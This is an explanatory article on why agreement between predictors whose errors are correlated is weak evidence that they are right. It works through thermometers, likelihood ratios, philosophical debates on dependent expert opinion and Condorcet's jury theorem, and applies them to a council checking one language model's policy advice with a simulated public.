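# Why agreement between predictors with correlated errors is weak evidence of accuracy

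## What are agreement, accuracy and correlated error?

When two sources give the same answer, people usually take the match as a sign that the answer is right. How good a sign it is depends on whether the sources tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied this problem, mostly for juries, measuring instruments and panels of experts. It now also arises in policy advice that uses language models, which learn from very large collections of text to answer questions in ordinary language.

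Suppose a city council asks a language model, the adviser, how the owners of flats in old buildings should split the cost of new lifts. The adviser recommends that owners on higher floors pay more. The council then prompts a similar model, the simulated public, to answer as several hundred of the city's residents, and most of these simulated residents approve. A simulated public can answer one persona at a time or give a single estimate for the whole city. Nobody can yet observe the scheme's effects, such as whether it would get lifts built or set neighbours against each other. The council wants to know how much more it should trust the adviser now that the simulated public approves.

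Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, interviewed 92 residents of an urban community about local matters, including paying for lifts. They also built a public web platform where a language model answers an official's questions about a policy as residents. The platform then generates a report on likely acceptance, friction and fairness, with suggested revisions, which the official can feed into another round before rolling out the policy. The platform runs on any language model, so an official who already takes advice from one could use the same model to simulate the residents.

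The approval looks like a second opinion because the two answers come from separate conversations and different roles, one expert and one popular, and neither model saw what the other wrote. In ordinary life, such a match is some evidence that the answers are right. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates the intuition with witnesses in court, where twenty people telling the same story seem much less likely to be mistaken than one. The simulated approval is also convenient. Models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human checkers, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) observes. A real survey takes money and time, and the policy's effects may be years away, so the simulated approval may be the only new information the council can get this month.

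### Two thermometers from one batch

A predictor is anything that answers a question that has a right answer, such as a person, an instrument, a statistical model or a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) applies the same condition to groups, whose reliability can be assessed only if their decisions can be correct or incorrect. A resident's dislike of the lift scheme is a preference, not an error, but a simulated public that puts approval at 70% is in error if the real residents would give 45%.

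Two thermometers from the same faulty batch both read about two degrees high. In a room at 20 degrees, one shows 22.1 and the other 21.9, so they agree to within 0.2 degrees even though both are off by about two degrees.

The error of a reading is the reading minus the true value, and it has two parts. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. A systematic error such as the extra two degrees is usually called bias, although JCGM uses that word only for an estimate of the systematic error.

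Averaging many readings shrinks the random part, and the average settles at 22 degrees, a precise wrong answer. Comparing the two thermometers does no better. Write T for the true temperature, b for the shared bias, and r₁ and r₂ for the random errors. The gap between the readings is then

(T + b + r₁) − (T + b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂.

Comparing the two thermometers can reveal large random errors in either one, or a difference between their biases. It cannot reveal the two-degree bias they share, because that bias cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. Testing specialists would say that the pair has high reliability, meaning consistent results, and poor validity, meaning that the results do not measure what they should.

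### Error rate and error correlation

The answers to many questions are either right or wrong. One such question is whether a room is at 21 degrees or above. Ignoring the small random errors, both thermometers give the wrong answer whenever the true temperature is at least 19 but below 21, and the right answer otherwise. If the room is in that range on one day in ten, each thermometer has an error rate, e, of 10% and an accuracy, 1 − e, of 90%. Both thermometers are wrong on exactly the same days.

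Error correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures this overlap. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then take the Pearson correlation, the standard measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together, between the two predictors' scores. For two predictors with the same error rate it comes to

ρ = (share of questions on which both are wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

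The term e² is the share of questions that both predictors would get wrong if their errors were independent. When e is 10%, e² is 1%, so two predictors that are both wrong on 1% of questions have a ρ of 0. The thermometers are both wrong 10% of the time, so their ρ is (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 1.

When errors are numerical, a low measured correlation does not rule out a constant bias that every predictor shares, because a constant bias does not affect a correlation. Over repeated readings of one room, the two thermometers' errors could have a ρ near zero even though each is two degrees off every time. A shared bias raises ρ only when it varies from case to case. For example, a shopkeeper might draw each pair of thermometers from one of many batches, some of which read high and some low. If the batch biases have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each thermometer adds its own random error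 with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, then ρ across the pairs is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

Agreement is simpler: it is the share of questions on which two predictors give the same answer. It is also a different quantity from ρ, since accurate predictors agree often for the good reason that both keep finding the truth. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the arithmetic for two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently. They match on at least 81% of questions, because both are right that often. On yes-or-no questions they also match on the 1% where both are wrong. Compare that pair with a much worse one:

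| Out of 100 yes-or-no questions | e = 10%, ρ = 0 | e = 40%, ρ = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 51 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 31 |
| **Agreement** | **82** | **82** |

Someone without the answer key sees 82 matches either way. Gorbett and colleagues point out that, in general, agreement includes both cases where the predictors are both right and cases where they make the same error, and only knowledge from outside the pair can separate the two.

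When a question has more than two possible answers, two predictors can both be wrong and still disagree. An observer can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, but ρ still counts the case as a joint failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both of two models got wrong, and found that the models gave the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Their measure and ρ capture slightly different things, so a figure for one does not convert directly into the other.

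### Conditional independence and common causes

Good predictors should correlate with each other, because they all tend to follow the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann show this with two competent jurors. If one thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is guilty, so the other juror probably thinks so too.

The useful condition is conditional independence, which means that once the right answer is known, learning one predictor's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose a room is known to be at 20 degrees and one thermometer reads 22. That reading doesn't help predict what a thermometer from another factory will show, but it helps a good deal with one from the same batch, because it suggests a fault in the batch.

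Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, show the difference with two diagrams. The simpler one has the truth at the top and the predictors in a row at the bottom, and its only arrows run from the truth to each predictor. The predictors are then conditionally independent, which means that, given the truth, an error by one does not make an error by another more or less likely.

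In the other diagram, a single arrow runs from the truth to a shared source, and an arrow runs from that source to every predictor, so the predictors learn about the truth only through the source. For a jury, the source is the evidence in court. Dietrich and List imagine that the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Jurors who reason well about the hair will then tend to make the same mistake. Even an observer who knows that the defendant is innocent can learn from the first juror's vote, since a guilty vote suggests that the evidence looks incriminating and that the next juror will vote the same way.

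The shared source is a common cause, something both predictors depend on that can make them wrong together. A common cause need not carry information about the truth. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, sunny weather puts every juror in a kinder mood and pushes them all towards acquittal. Similarly, the room's temperature affects each thermometer's reading directly, but the batch fault also affects both readings.

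Predictors can make correlated errors without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influenced another. A secret ballot prevents influence but does not remove common causes, which the encyclopedia says include shared evidence, shared language, concepts and methods, and surroundings such as noise or heat. For language models, the obvious candidate for a common cause is training text. Two models from rival companies have probably learned from many of the same web pages and books, so a false claim that circulates widely there can reach both.

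### Three reasons for agreement

Two predictors may agree because both are right, because the same hard question misled both, or because both inherited the same mistake. For example, two sound thermometers hung in the shade agree because they both show the air temperature. In direct sun they also agree, but they read several degrees too high, as almost any thermometer would there, whoever made it. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch agree in the shade but are both wrong because they share a manufacturing defect.

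The two kinds of joint failure need different remedies. Buying a thermometer from another maker would expose the batch fault but wouldn't help with the sun. The stray hair is like the sun, because even an ideal juror would misread it, so recruiting jurors from another town would not help. In the council's case, a hard question might be how neighbours will behave under a cost-sharing rule that no city has tried, where the natural guess could mislead every kind of adviser, including humans. An inherited mistake might be a confident claim about lift schemes that many websites copied from one bad report. A predictor that had never learned from those websites could catch the copied mistake, but probably not the wrong guess about neighbours.

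Hard questions can produce a positive ρ even between predictors with no shared origin. Suppose two predictors answer 100 questions. Both always get the 50 easy ones right, and each has a 40% chance of getting each of the 50 hard ones wrong, independently of the other. On average, each gets 20 wrong and both are wrong on 8, which gives a ρ of 0.25. If their errors were spread independently over all 100 questions, both would be wrong on only 4 on average. A measured correlation is therefore good evidence that predictors fail together, but much weaker evidence of why they do.

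### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Even odds are 1 to 1, and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Odds are convenient because new evidence multiplies them by a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an adviser endorses 80% of the policies that would work and 20% of those that would not, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a council that started at even odds should move to 4 to 1.

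The likelihood ratio of a second endorsement has to be calculated given that the first has already happened. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided that the rate is the same for the guru's true beliefs and false ones. A second opinion adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. The second thermometer from the faulty batch does not meet this condition, because if the first reads 21 degrees or above, the second will too, whether the room is at 25 degrees or 20.

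## How much should agreement between two predictors raise confidence?

For yes-or-no questions, you can calculate how often two predictors agree, and how often they are right when they agree, from their error rates and the correlation between their errors. A likelihood ratio then shows how much someone who already has one predictor's answer should change their confidence when a second predictor, here called the checker, gives the same answer.

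### From error rates to joint errors

When two predictors have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, ρ is the covariance of their error scores divided by both standard deviations. The covariance is the share of questions on which both are wrong, minus e₁e₂, and the scores of a predictor with error rate e have a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)). Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

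The product e₁e₂ is again the overlap from independent errors, and everything after the plus sign is extra overlap that comes from correlation.

A checker with a lower ρ is therefore not always better, because it may also make more mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues apply the same formula to pairs of language models that judge false claims, and count how often both models accept one. In one test, they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different model families had an average ρ of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a different classifier, the cross-family pairs again had a lower correlation, but both models accepted a false claim slightly more often than in same-family pairs (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

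The share of questions that both predictors get right follows from the joint errors. Adding e₁ and e₂ counts every joint error twice, so at least one predictor is wrong on a share e₁ + e₂ − P(both wrong), and both are right on the rest:

P(both right) = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + P(both wrong).

On a yes-or-no question, the predictors agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

P(right given agreement) = P(both right) / (P(both right) + P(both wrong)).

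### Two predictors that are each 70% accurate

When both error rates are 30%, independent errors would coincide on 9% of questions, and the correlation adds 21% times ρ. For four values of ρ, the results are:

| ρ | Both right, out of 1,000 | Both wrong, out of 1,000 | Agreement | Right, given agreement | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 90 | 58% | 84% | 2.33 |
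| 0.4 | 574 | 174 | 75% | 77% | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 658 | 258 | 92% | 72% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70% | 1 |

As the correlation between two predictors' errors rises, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Higher correlation adds the same number of questions to the joint successes and the joint failures, but there are far fewer joint failures to begin with. Moving from a ρ of 0 to a ρ of 0.8 adds 168 questions to each column, which increases joint successes by about a third and nearly triples joint failures. Ranking pairs by how often they agree would put the pair in the bottom row first, even though its checker contributes nothing.

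The likelihood ratio in the last column is for an observer who already has one predictor's answer and then learns that the checker agrees. If that answer is right, the checker matches it with probability 1 − e + ρe. If it is wrong, the checker matches it with probability e + ρ(1 − e). So

likelihood ratio of agreement = (1 − e + ρe) / (e + ρ(1 − e)).

A predictor that is 70% accurate has 7 to 3 odds of being right. If a second predictor agrees with it and ρ is 0.4, those odds increase by a factor of 1.41 to about 3.3 to 1, or 77%.

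When the error rates are equal and ρ lies between 0 and 1, the checker matches the other predictor exactly as often as it would if it copied that predictor on a random share ρ of questions and worked independently on the rest. For example, a ρ of 0.8 is equivalent to copying four answers in five.

Correlated errors weaken the evidence from agreement more when the predictors are accurate than when they are mediocre. If both are 90% accurate, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 when their errors are independent but only about 2 when their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.4. The ratio cannot exceed 1/ρ, however accurate the predictors are, so the limit is 2.5 when ρ is 0.4 and 1.25 when ρ is 0.8.

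These figures all average over yes and no answers. Applying them to a particular yes assumes that the predictors err as often, and that their errors overlap as much, on true claims as on false ones, which isn't the case for many predictors. Suppose two predictors each accept 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and are conditionally independent. On an even mix of true and false claims, each is 70% accurate. If both say yes, the second yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, because the second predictor also accepts half of false claims. If both say no, the second no multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 5.

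### What the error rates alone allow

Often nobody knows ρ. The error rates still set limits on joint error, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(e₁, e₂).

The upper limit on how often two predictors are both wrong is the error rate of the more accurate one. The lower limit is zero unless their error rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some of their errors must fall on the same questions. Gorbett and colleagues found such totals on false claims in just over half of the comparisons, because the models' written answers leaned so heavily towards yes.

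The limits can be far apart. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one predictor has an error rate of 10% and the other 5%. Both would be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 5% at the upper limit. If the predictors have these error rates on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right 99.4% of the time with independent errors and 94.7% of the time at the upper limit.

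The 94.7% is slightly lower than the better predictor's 95% accuracy, so agreement here is a reason for a little less confidence. At the upper limit, the weaker predictor repeats every mistake the better one makes and adds some of its own. It agrees with the better predictor every time the better predictor is wrong, but only 90 times in 95 when the better predictor is right.

This happens at a ρ of only 0.69. When two predictors have different error rates, ρ cannot reach 1, because one predictor must make some mistakes that the other avoids. A moderate ρ can therefore occur even when the errors overlap as much as the error rates permit, so Gorbett and colleagues also report ρ as a share of its maximum possible value.

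In the best case, two predictors that are each 70% accurate could in principle never be wrong on the same question, which would give their errors a correlation ρ of about −0.43. They would agree on only 40% of questions, but every answer they agreed on would be right.

### Disagreement as an alarm

When two predictors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are equal, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so confidence in either answer falls to 50% for any error correlation ρ below 1. Correlation makes disagreement rarer, but by the same factor, 1 − ρ, whether the first predictor is right or wrong. For predictors with error rate e, the likelihood ratio of disagreement is therefore e/(1 − e) regardless of ρ, or 3/7 when they are 70% accurate.

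At a ρ of 0.8, then, an observer who starts at 70% confidence moves up to 72% if the checker agrees and down to 50% if it doesn't. The check is therefore more useful for finding questions that deserve a closer look than for deciding which ones can be left alone.

A correlated alarm seldom goes off, however. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate predictor's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing:

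coverage = 1 − P(both wrong) / min(e₁, e₂).

Coverage in the four rows of the table is 70%, 42%, 14% and 0%. At a ρ of 0.8, the checker agrees with about six in seven mistakes, so a long run without disagreements is also weak evidence of accuracy.

When two predictors have different error rates, a disagreement should lower confidence in the less accurate one more. If the error rates are 5% and 10% and the errors are independent, the more accurate predictor is right in 68% of disagreements, well below its overall accuracy of 95%.

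### Questions with many possible answers

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Two people who add up a long column of figures and both get 48,317 are probably right, because two separate slips would rarely lead to the same total.

Suppose that each predictor has error rate e, that whether one is right is independent of whether the other is, and that two wrong answers coincide with probability s. If the observer already has a right answer, the checker matches it with probability 1 − e. If the answer is wrong, the checker must also be wrong and must pick the same wrong answer, which has probability e × s. Hence

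likelihood ratio of agreement = (1 − e) / (e·s).

On a question with four options, s is 1/3 if predictors choose at random among the three wrong options when they err. At an error rate of 30%, agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises confidence from 70% to 94%. If s is 0.6, the ratio is 3.9 and agreement raises confidence only to 90%. With only two options, s is 1 and the ratio is 2.33, as in the table.

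The number of possible answers matters less than how many of them are tempting. The world has thousands of cities, but people who get the capital of Australia wrong often say Sydney, so two of them may well give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that language models also share wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so an s based on random guessing would overstate how much their agreement should raise confidence.

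Correlated errors and tempting wrong answers compound each other. If ρ is not zero, the likelihood ratio becomes

(1 − e + ρe) / (s(e + ρ(1 − e))).

With an error rate of 30%, a ρ of 0.4 and an s of 0.6, this is 2.36, almost the same as for two independent predictors on a yes-or-no question. Here the correlation cancels almost all the benefit of having more than two possible answers.

Disagreement also lowers confidence slightly more, because both predictors may be wrong in different ways. With independent errors and an s of 1/3, confidence in each answer after a disagreement is 44% rather than 50%.

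### Can a dependent opinion add anything?

Philosophers have argued over whether someone who relies on another person's opinion can ever strengthen the case for it. Goldman's guru, whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, is the standard example of agreement that adds nothing. In *Experts*, Goldman reaches that result by splitting the evidence from two believers into two factors. If X is the guru's belief in a claim H, and Y is the follower's belief in H, then

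P(X and Y given H) / P(X and Y given not-H)
= [P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)].

The bracket containing Y is the likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement, given the guru's opinion. Goldman calls a follower a "non-discriminating reflector" if that ratio is 1. Such a follower's agreement adds no evidence even if the follower is accurate, since someone who believes exactly what the guru believes is exactly as accurate as the guru.

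For the ratio to exceed 1, the follower needs some way of noticing when the guru is wrong. Goldman describes two. The follower might gather evidence without the guru, as a separate eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment would. Or the follower might listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections the guru never considered, and agree only after answering them.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. According to *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, Goldman assumes that a claim is no more probable when the expert and the follower both believe it than when the expert alone does. Coady's counterexample is a weather forecaster whose followers know little about weather but know the forecaster's record. They may still be good judges of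 forecasters, a skill Coady calls meta-expertise.

Suppose half of all forecasters are good and get 90% of yes-or-no forecasts right, while the other half guess and get 50% right. A listener who can't tell which kind a forecaster is should be 70% confident in the forecast. A neighbour with no independent evidence about the weather then repeats it. If the neighbour follows 80% of the good forecasters and only 20% of the guessers, the forecaster now has an 80% chance of being good, and the listener's confidence should rise to 82%. The neighbour's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.95.

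If the listener already knew that the forecaster was good, the same agreement would have a ratio of 1, because the neighbour follows good forecasters as often when they are wrong as when they are right. However many neighbours agreed, they could only convince the listener that the forecaster is good, so their agreement cannot raise confidence above 90%.

Goldman and Coady therefore make different assumptions about what the listener knows. Goldman's ratio is 1 if the follower would follow anyone, or if the listener has already settled how reliable the expert is. Coady assumes that the expert's reliability is still in doubt and that followers choose whom to follow with some skill. From the listener's point of view, these followers are more likely to agree with a right forecast than with a wrong one, which meets Goldman's own condition for extra weight. Coady's example shows that a dependent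 believer need not be a blind follower, but Goldman's arithmetic still holds.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their view of human-caused warming, they would be well placed to judge which colleagues to trust. Coady extends the idea to rumours because people tend to repeat only what they find plausible, but Alexandra is less convinced. Members of a group with the same false beliefs will find the same false stories plausible, so a rumour's spread among them does not support it. In the forecasting example, such people would follow the guessers as readily as the good forecasters.

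### Copying, checking and predictable agreement

Jennifer Lackey defends dependent opinions on different grounds. *Introduction* (Christensen and Lackey, 2013), the opening chapter of a book on disagreement, describes her target as the common assumption that several people of equal standing count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains that Lackey distinguishes autonomous from non-autonomous dependence. Non-autonomous believers simply repeat what the source says, while autonomous believers rely on the source but also assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe.

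Barnett tests the distinction with a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. In one version, Chad checks the copied answer and has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. If he never changes a right answer, he agrees with Beth every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If Beth is right 70% of the time, Chad's agreement raises confidence in her answer to 82%. An equally accurate student working independently would have raised it to 84%. So Lackey is right that an opinion can begin as a copy and still be evidence, if the checking catches real mistakes. If Chad always kept the copied answer after checking it, the ratio would be 1.

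Lackey accepts that someone who blindly repeats another person's opinion adds no evidence, but denies that this supports a rule against counting dependent opinions. Blind copying is not a rational way to form beliefs, so on Lackey's definition the copier is not the equal of the person copied. Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is equally rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way the birds strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker has no reason to favour the millions, because they were certain to agree with one another and so count as one opinion.

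Two people's opinions can be dependent even if neither influenced the other, as with the people who go by the strut, who may never have met. Barnett's test is whether an observer could have predicted that the opinions would match. If the observer can be certain of the second opinion after learning the first, the second adds no evidence. Barnett applies the same test to a student, Chad, who vets Beth's reliability before copying from her. If the observer doesn't yet know what Chad concluded, their agreement is evidence that he found her reliable. If the observer already knows that he did, his judgement is the evidence, and it would count just as much if he had missed the exam.

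Agreement can also be uninformative when it isn't guaranteed. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on anything but a six, and writes the opposite on a six. Chad therefore agrees with Beth five times in six whether Beth is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and their agreement should not raise confidence in the answer. An observer might still take Chad for a decent and fairly independent checker, because if Beth is right 90% of the time, Chad is right 77% of the time and ρ between their errors is only about 0.47.

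### Which claims do the shared errors fall on?

Whether agreement is better evidence when experts are more independent depends on what else is held equal. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, offers a proof that it is better evidence when experts are less directly influenced by one another's opinions. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that this result depends on one of Dellsén's assumptions. Dellsén compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a claim, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. But the more dependent group agrees more often overall, so all of its extra agreement must fall on false claims. If the two groups were instead equally likely to agree on false claims, the more dependent group's agreement would be better evidence.

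Two experts who each accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones illustrate Wright's point. If their errors are independent, both accept 49% of true claims and 9% of false ones, so a joint yes has a likelihood ratio of 5.4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 on false claims only, both accept 17.4% of false claims and the ratio falls to 2.8. If the same correlation holds on true claims only, both accept 57.4% of true claims and the ratio rises to 6.4, but a joint no becomes weaker evidence that a claim is false. When the correlation is the same for both kinds of claim, as in the formulas above, the ratio is 3.3, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

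Wright still values independence, but for its effect on how groups reason. Experts with different skills and knowledge can raise different objections, so they are less likely to accept a false claim together. Discussion can help even while making their opinions more dependent. For example, one expert may explain an argument that lets a colleague rule out an alternative, after which both accept the right answer for good reasons. Ten identical experts who never spoke to one another would have no such advantage, and Wright compares their agreement to checking the same evidence ten times.

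## Does a larger majority become reliable when votes are correlated?

When errors are correlated, one agreeing checker adds little evidence, but the many votes of a jury or an electorate might together add enough to make the majority reliable. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority of fairly accurate voters becomes almost infallible as their number grows, provided that they vote independently. Later writers have worked out how much of this result holds when votes are correlated.

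### Condorcet's theorem

A group of n voters answers a yes-or-no question and adopts whichever answer gets more votes. The number n is odd, so there are no ties. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same accuracy p (the 1 − e of earlier sections), that p lies between 1/2 and 1, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the probability that the majority is right as

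Mₙ(p, 0) = Σ [n! / (h!(n − h)!)] pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

The 0 stands for zero correlation. Each term is the probability that exactly h voters are right, and the sum covers every h that makes a majority.

If three voters are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 78.4%. Majority accuracy rises to about 90% with nine such voters, 98% with 25, and more than 99.99% with 101.

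If voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. This follows from the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to p, the probability that each vote is correct. Among 100 voters who are 70% accurate, that share has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so it rarely falls the 20 points needed to lose the majority. Among 10,000 voters, the standard deviation is under half a point. The majority also approaches certainty when voters are only 51% accurate, but it takes far more of them.

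By the same reasoning, if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

### Following an opinion leader

Votes can become correlated because people follow an opinion leader. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied dependence in committees and in machines that work as long as most of their components do. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, explains their opinion-leader model and expresses it in terms of correlations.

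The leader does not vote but has an opinion, which is right with probability p. Each voter adopts the leader's opinion with probability π and otherwise makes an independent judgement that is also right with probability p, so every voter's accuracy is p. Two voters' errors are linked only if both follow the leader, which happens with probability π². Karge shows that the correlation ρ is also π².

When the leader is right, most voters in a large group will be right as well. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and judging well, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large majority will overrule a mistaken leader only if this exceeds 1/2, so the condition for reaching certainty is

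π < 1 − 1/(2p).

For voters who are 70% accurate, the threshold is a π of 0.286, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.082. A large enough electorate is almost sure to be right if π is just below the threshold, but if π is just above it, the electorate is right only when the leader is. Millions of voters together are then 70% accurate, the same as a single voter.

### How much correlation is too much?

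In 1992, Krishna Ladha published a limit on correlation that does not depend on particular assumptions about leaders. As *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) summarises it, both parts of Condorcet's conclusion hold if the average correlation between voters stays below an upper bound, which is lower for larger juries.

The reason is that correlation stops the share of correct votes from settling down. If every voter has accuracy p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of that share is

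p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

As n grows, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks towards zero if the votes are independent, but only to ρp(1 − p) if they have a fixed positive correlation ρ. When p is 0.7 and ρ is 0.4, that limit is 0.084, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The share of correct votes still averages 70%, but it varies widely from one question to the next, however many voters are added.

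Peleg and Zamir turn this into general conditions, which also cover voters with different accuracies. Certainty in the limit is guaranteed if average accuracy stays above 1/2 and

variance of the share of correct votes / (average accuracy − 1/2)²

shrinks to zero. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance that a quantity strays at least a distance d from its average is at most its variance divided by d². Here d is the margin by which average accuracy exceeds 1/2.

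Peleg and Zamir also prove necessary conditions. One is that the majority cannot approach certainty if, in the long run, the voters' average accuracy is less than 1/2 plus the variance of the share of correct votes. Some surprising cases meet the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones. Suppose that slightly more than half of the voters are always right, while the rest all copy one unreliable person. The majority is then never wrong, even though the copiers' votes remain perfectly correlated as their number grows.

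The example with a p of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.4 also falls into the gap. Its ratio is 0.084/0.04, which does not shrink to zero, but its accuracy of 0.7 is above the required 0.584. Its majority still cannot approach certainty. For the majority always to be right, the share of correct votes would have to stay between 1/2 and 1. A quantity confined to that range with an average of 0.7 has a variance of at most (1 − 0.7)(0.7 − 0.5), or 0.06, but the variance here is 0.084. At this accuracy, a group of voters with the same ρ for every pair can approach certainty only if ρ is 0.286 or less.

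Correlation has to be lower still to guarantee that the majority vote of a large group is at least as accurate as one voter. For a large enough group, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives this guarantee when ρ is below ((p − 1/2)/p)². At 70% accuracy the limit is 0.082, the same as the opinion-leader threshold. Above the limit, whether the majority is at least as accurate as one voter depends on how the errors are arranged.

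### The same correlation, different majorities

Pairwise correlations describe how often two voters are wrong together, but the accuracy of a majority vote among three or more voters also depends on how often larger groups are wrong together. Kaniovski shows that these larger shared errors can greatly affect the majority's accuracy.

To get a single answer, Kaniovski first assumes that every pair of voters has the same correlation and that there is no further correlation among three or more. The majority is then right with probability

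Mₙ(p, ρ) = Mₙ(p, 0) + ρn(n − 1)(0.5 − p) · C(n − 2, (n − 1)/2) · (p(1 − p))^((n − 1)/2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. For voters who are better than chance, 0.5 − p is negative, so positive correlation always lowers the result. With three voters, a p of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.4, the formula gives 0.784 − 0.101, or 68.3%. The majority is less accurate than a single voter.

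Adding two voters, for a total of five, lowers the majority's accuracy to 62.5%. Kaniovski proves that enlarging a jury with positive correlation can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it beyond that size. At a ρ of 0.4, however, the formula never reaches the sizes where enlargement helps. With seven voters it already gives negative probabilities, which no real arrangement of votes can have. In general, the formula is valid only when ρ is at most 2/(n − 1), so it can describe a large jury only if the members are almost independent.

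A standard alternative, the beta-binomial model, assumes that questions vary in difficulty. Each question has its own probability that a voter will get it right, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Voters answer any given question independently, so their errors are correlated only because everyone finds the same questions hard. A beta distribution with parameters 1.05 and 0.45 gives the same p of 0.7 and ρ of 0.4, but now a majority of three is right 72.2% of the time.

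| Out of 10,000 questions | Kaniovski's formula | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 5,194 | 5,002 |
| Two right | 1,638 | 2,214 |
| One right | 2,142 | 1,566 |
| None right | 1,026 | 1,218 |
| **Majority right** | **6,832** | **7,216** |

In both columns, each voter is right on 7,000 questions and any two voters are both right on 5,740, so even perfect measurements of each voter's accuracy and every pairwise correlation would not distinguish the columns. Yet the majority is more accurate than a single voter in one column and less accurate in the other.

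The difference comes from how the errors are grouped across questions. A majority vote of three is right if only one predictor errs, and wrong whether two or all three err. The beta-binomial model has more questions with one or three errors, and fewer with exactly two.

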